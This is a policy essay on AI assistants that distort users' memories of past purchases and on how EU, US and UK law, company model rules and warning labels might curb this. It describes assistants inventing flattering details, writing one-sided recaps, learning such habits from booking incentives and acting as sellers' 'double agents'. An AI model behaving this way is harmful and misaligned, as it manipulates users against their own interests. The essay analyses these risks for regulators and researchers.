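The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to negotiate it. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert comments, includes a timeline on which the whole act would apply by 2030 at the latest. A regulation with the same core rules would then replace the current directive, and the Commission could enforce it directly in some cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

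The proposal would help with two of the weaknesses in current law. It would ban all traders, not only online platforms, from using manipulative interfaces, though it would still be debatable whether a sentence in a chatbot's reply is part of the interface. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal would also write into law that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. A company that misled people about past conversations to keep them using its assistant could then break the rules even if those people bought nothing.

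In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general. This ban would have applied more directly to memory shaping, but the proposal left it out. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal restricts profiling for advertisements only where the trader is reasonably certain that the person is a minor or where the profiling uses sensitive data, such as health data. A note that a guest loves hotel breakfasts is not sensitive in this sense.

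The proposal also contains rules for AI agents that make purchases. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, explains that users would choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds, or none. An agent asking for approval would have to name the seller and the price. Agents would also have to provide further information, to stop them from becoming "double agents" that also serve the seller. Busch welcomes these rules because neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act covers buying agents, while Sibony and colleagues think it is not yet clear how well they would protect people. If an agent asked a guest to approve a second stay at a hotel, it would have to tell her the price and who ran the hotel, but these rules don't appear to require it to mention that she had quarrelled with the hotel over a refund.

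### The United States and the United Kingdom

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not the company intended to mislead them. The false claim about breakfast could qualify if the guest was deciding where to stay. The one-sided recap could also qualify, as a half-truth, depending on what she had asked for.

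The FTC's unfairness test fits the learned habit better. The FTC must show that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit to them or to competition. A guest can't easily avoid an influence she doesn't notice. The FTC has also accepted since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial. If 100,000 guests lost €30 each, the €3 million total could count as substantial injury under the FTC's test, although none of the individual losses would be significant under the AI Act.

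In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, a company with an AI writing assistant, of generating detailed reviews whose specifics had no relation to what users had typed. The generous breakfast got into the guest's draft in almost the same way. Rytr accepted an order not to offer a review-writing service. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and in December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order unduly burdened innovation. In 2024 the FTC was concerned about the people who might read the reviews, and it did not consider whether a false detail could change the writer's own memory.

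In September 2025, as part of another inquiry, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions and how they profit from people's use of them. The agency was mainly concerned about children and teenagers. Such an order is a way to collect information and is not an accusation of breaking the law.

State law can be more specific. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires them to identify advertisements clearly and disclose any sponsorship. It also forbids suppliers from using what a person types to decide whether to show her an advertisement or which product to advertise. A similar rule for travel assistants would stop a hotel's advertisement from appearing because a guest had just reminisced about her stay. But Utah limited the law to mental health, where people disclose more and have more to lose.

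In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains rules on misleading actions and omissions much like the EU's. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able, without going to court first, to rule that a company broke them and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover.

### What companies tell their own models

Company rules sometimes describe memory shaping more precisely than the law does. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, bars Claude from creating false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication, which covers one-sided recaps of a user's experience. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it talks about but may not turn it against users' basic interests. For example, a hotel chain could have Claude discuss only the chain's own hotels, but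 could not have it deceive guests about their past stays in ways that harmed them.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The 2025 versions barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal on its own, and listed concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis among the ways a model might wrongly steer a user. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI now relies more on the model's judgement, so an outsider may find it harder to point to the sentence that a flattering recap violates.

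Both documents describe how a company wants its model to behave, but training can produce different behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec already instructed models not to be sycophantic when the company released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. A model could likewise be instructed not to distort anyone's past and still praise a breakfast because its notes record that the guest enjoyed it.

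Users generally can't enforce these rules, and a company can change them when it likes. Regulators have some power to enforce them, because a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers. Precise promises are the easiest to enforce this way. OpenAI's promise of answer independence is a factual claim, so an investigator with access to its systems could show it to be false, but it would be difficult to prove in court that a company had cared too little about its users.

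OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires makers of the most capable models to assess risks including harmful manipulation. The code focuses on distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Making many people remember their holidays slightly more fondly might fit the words "large populations", but the drafters probably weren't worried about that.

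### Do warnings and labels protect memory?

Most of these laws and rules rely partly on disclosure. A warning is easy to add and leaves people free to listen to the assistant anyway. Experiments on the misinformation effect suggest roughly how much a warning would help.

Greene, Flynn and Loftus (1982), in *Inducing Resistance to Misleading Information*, varied when people learned that an account of an event might be wrong. A warning helped only if it came immediately before they read the account, and then only a little, apparently because they read more slowly and carefully. This suggests that a guest who read a recap in October may not be protected by learning in March that it was unreliable.

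Later research is more encouraging. *How to Protect Eyewitness Memory Against the Misinformation Effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 studies of warnings given after the misinformation. On average, the warnings cut the effect to less than half its original size. They worked better when researchers explained that the account had contained false details and why than when they only advised people to be careful. If a warning worked as well against the chatbot that questioned witnesses to a robbery, the chatbot's 16-point effect after a week would fall to less than 8 points.

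*Protecting Memory from Misinformation* (Karanian et al., 2020) compared warnings given before and after people heard false information. Participants watched a silent video of a crime, took a memory test, and then listened to an account in which some details were wrong. Those who were warned, whether before or after the account, made fewer errors on the final test than those who weren't. Brain scans also showed that they had more activity in visual areas and less in auditory areas, as if they were drawing more on the video and less on the account. But all the participants had practised recalling the video before they heard anything false, and most guests won't have done that.

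Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. In *Tainted Truth*, Echterhoff, Groll and Hirst (2007) found that warned people became worse at recognising real details of an event if the discredited account had also mentioned them. A guest who learned that her recap was unreliable might begin to doubt her accurate memory of the beach as well as the false detail about breakfast.

The warnings in these experiments were also much stronger than an ordinary label. The researchers told people, usually once, that a particular account was unreliable, and then tested them on it. A general disclaimer under every chat that the assistant can make mistakes applies equally to everything the assistant says, and regular users have probably stopped reading it. The word "Sponsored" identifies who paid, but a guest would have to work out that her memory might be affected. In the book experiment by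 Salvi and colleagues, labels and a warning together made little difference to how many people chose sponsored books.

A disclaimer may protect the company better than it protects the user. Under the AI Act guidelines, telling users about a system's limits helps a provider show that a false statement was incidental. A notice beside the doubtful detail would be more useful. Next to the phrase about the generous breakfast, for example, the guest could read that the assistant had written it and that in September she had complained of an empty buffet. Nobody seems to have tested a notice like this, but it resembles the specific explanations that worked best in Blank and Launay's analysis.

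### Rules aimed at the problem

*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) proposes a general duty for companies that people trust and rely on, forbidding them to use data or design products in ways that conflict with those people's interests. All three cases would be easier to decide under this rule, because a court would ask whose interests the assistant served and would not need to decide whether a reply was false or counted as advertising. A company that rewarded its assistant for bookings and ignored evidence of false recaps would have put its own interests first.

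The main criticism of the duty is that it conflicts with companies' business models. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, argue that a company that relies on targeted advertising cannot easily be loyal to its users while it also owes loyalty to its shareholders, and that a vague duty may distract lawmakers from changing the business model itself. The strength of this objection depends on how a company makes money. A company funded by subscriptions could accept a duty of loyalty with little loss of revenue, while one that takes commissions would have to give some up.

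Other proposals build the duty into existing consumer law. The DSA Observatory would treat exploiting "digital asymmetry", a company's advantage in knowledge and control over its users, as a failure of professional diligence. An assistant with a better record of a guest's complaint than her own memory clearly gives the company such an advantage. BEUC wants professional diligence to require fairness by design and by default. Neither proposal specifies which recap the assistant should write.

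A narrower rule could forbid companies from rewarding an assistant for how fondly users remember a purchase. This would remove the clearest incentive for the learned habit, but the rule would be hard to define. Almost every customer survey measures remembered satisfaction, so a broad ban would also stop companies from finding out about bad hotels. A ban limited to survey scores would miss bookings and return visits, which can reward the same habit. It might be better to let companies use any of these signals as long as they test whether the winning replies describe users' pasts less accurately than the losing ones. Companies could run this test with records they already have.

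Another possible rule would keep sponsored content out of conversations about a user's own past. OpenAI already keeps advertisements away from chats about health and politics, so this is technically possible, and reviews and recaps are probably a small part of what advertisers pay for. But people often recall and plan in the same sentence, as when a guest asks for "somewhere like last year", so a cautious system would have to remove advertisements from a good deal of ordinary travel planning. The rule also would not cover the false breakfast unless someone had paid for it.

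The most promising rule may be to give people their original records. An assistant that tells a guest what she thought of a hotel could be required to link to the message in which she said it, show the date, and mark any text the assistant wrote for her. She could then see that the only source for the false breakfast was the assistant's own draft. The rule would help less with the one-sided recap, since a guest who has forgotten the refund dispute won't search for it. The assistant would also have to remind her of her complaints before she booked again.

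People in the EU already have a right to obtain their data and have errors corrected, but a large file that arrives weeks after a request is of little use to someone choosing a hotel tonight. Showing old messages also reduces privacy, because the assistant has to keep them. The guest should be able to delete her September complaint, even though she would then have nothing to check a later recap against.

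### Would such rules ban ordinary persuasion?

Hotels want guests to go home with pleasant memories, so they leave chocolates on the pillow on the last night, photograph smiling families and send Christmas cards. A rule against everything that improves a customer's memory of a purchase would forbid most of these practices, and would also stop a friend from telling the customer that the trip was better than she remembers. People reconstruct their memories with or without a chatbot, so regulators could find an influence on memory almost anywhere they looked.

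European law allows some persuasion. The European Commission states that common and legitimate advertising is not manipulative in itself. It distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether it is open, accurate and leaves the person free to weigh it up. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also allows exaggeration that nobody would take literally. "Guests love our breakfast" would probably pass both tests, even if it made some guests remember a better breakfast than they had.

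When an assistant tells a guest that she loved the breakfast, it is making a factual claim about her. The claim comes from a service that keeps her records and that she has asked for help. A rule could require such claims to match the available records without restricting advertisements, compliments or Christmas cards. A hotel could still praise its terrace, as long as the assistant did not present the praise as the guest's own memory.

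This reply works less well for the one-sided recap, in which every statement is true. People often want a one-sided recap, and a law that made assistants mention every quarrel would spoil many recaps meant as keepsakes. A possible compromise is a rule that depends on how the person will use the recap. An assistant could leave out the refund dispute when she wants a souvenir, but would have to mention it when she asks whether to go back. Companies would sometimes misjudge what she wanted, and a regulator would have to forgive honest mistakes while watching for mistakes that always favoured the hotel.
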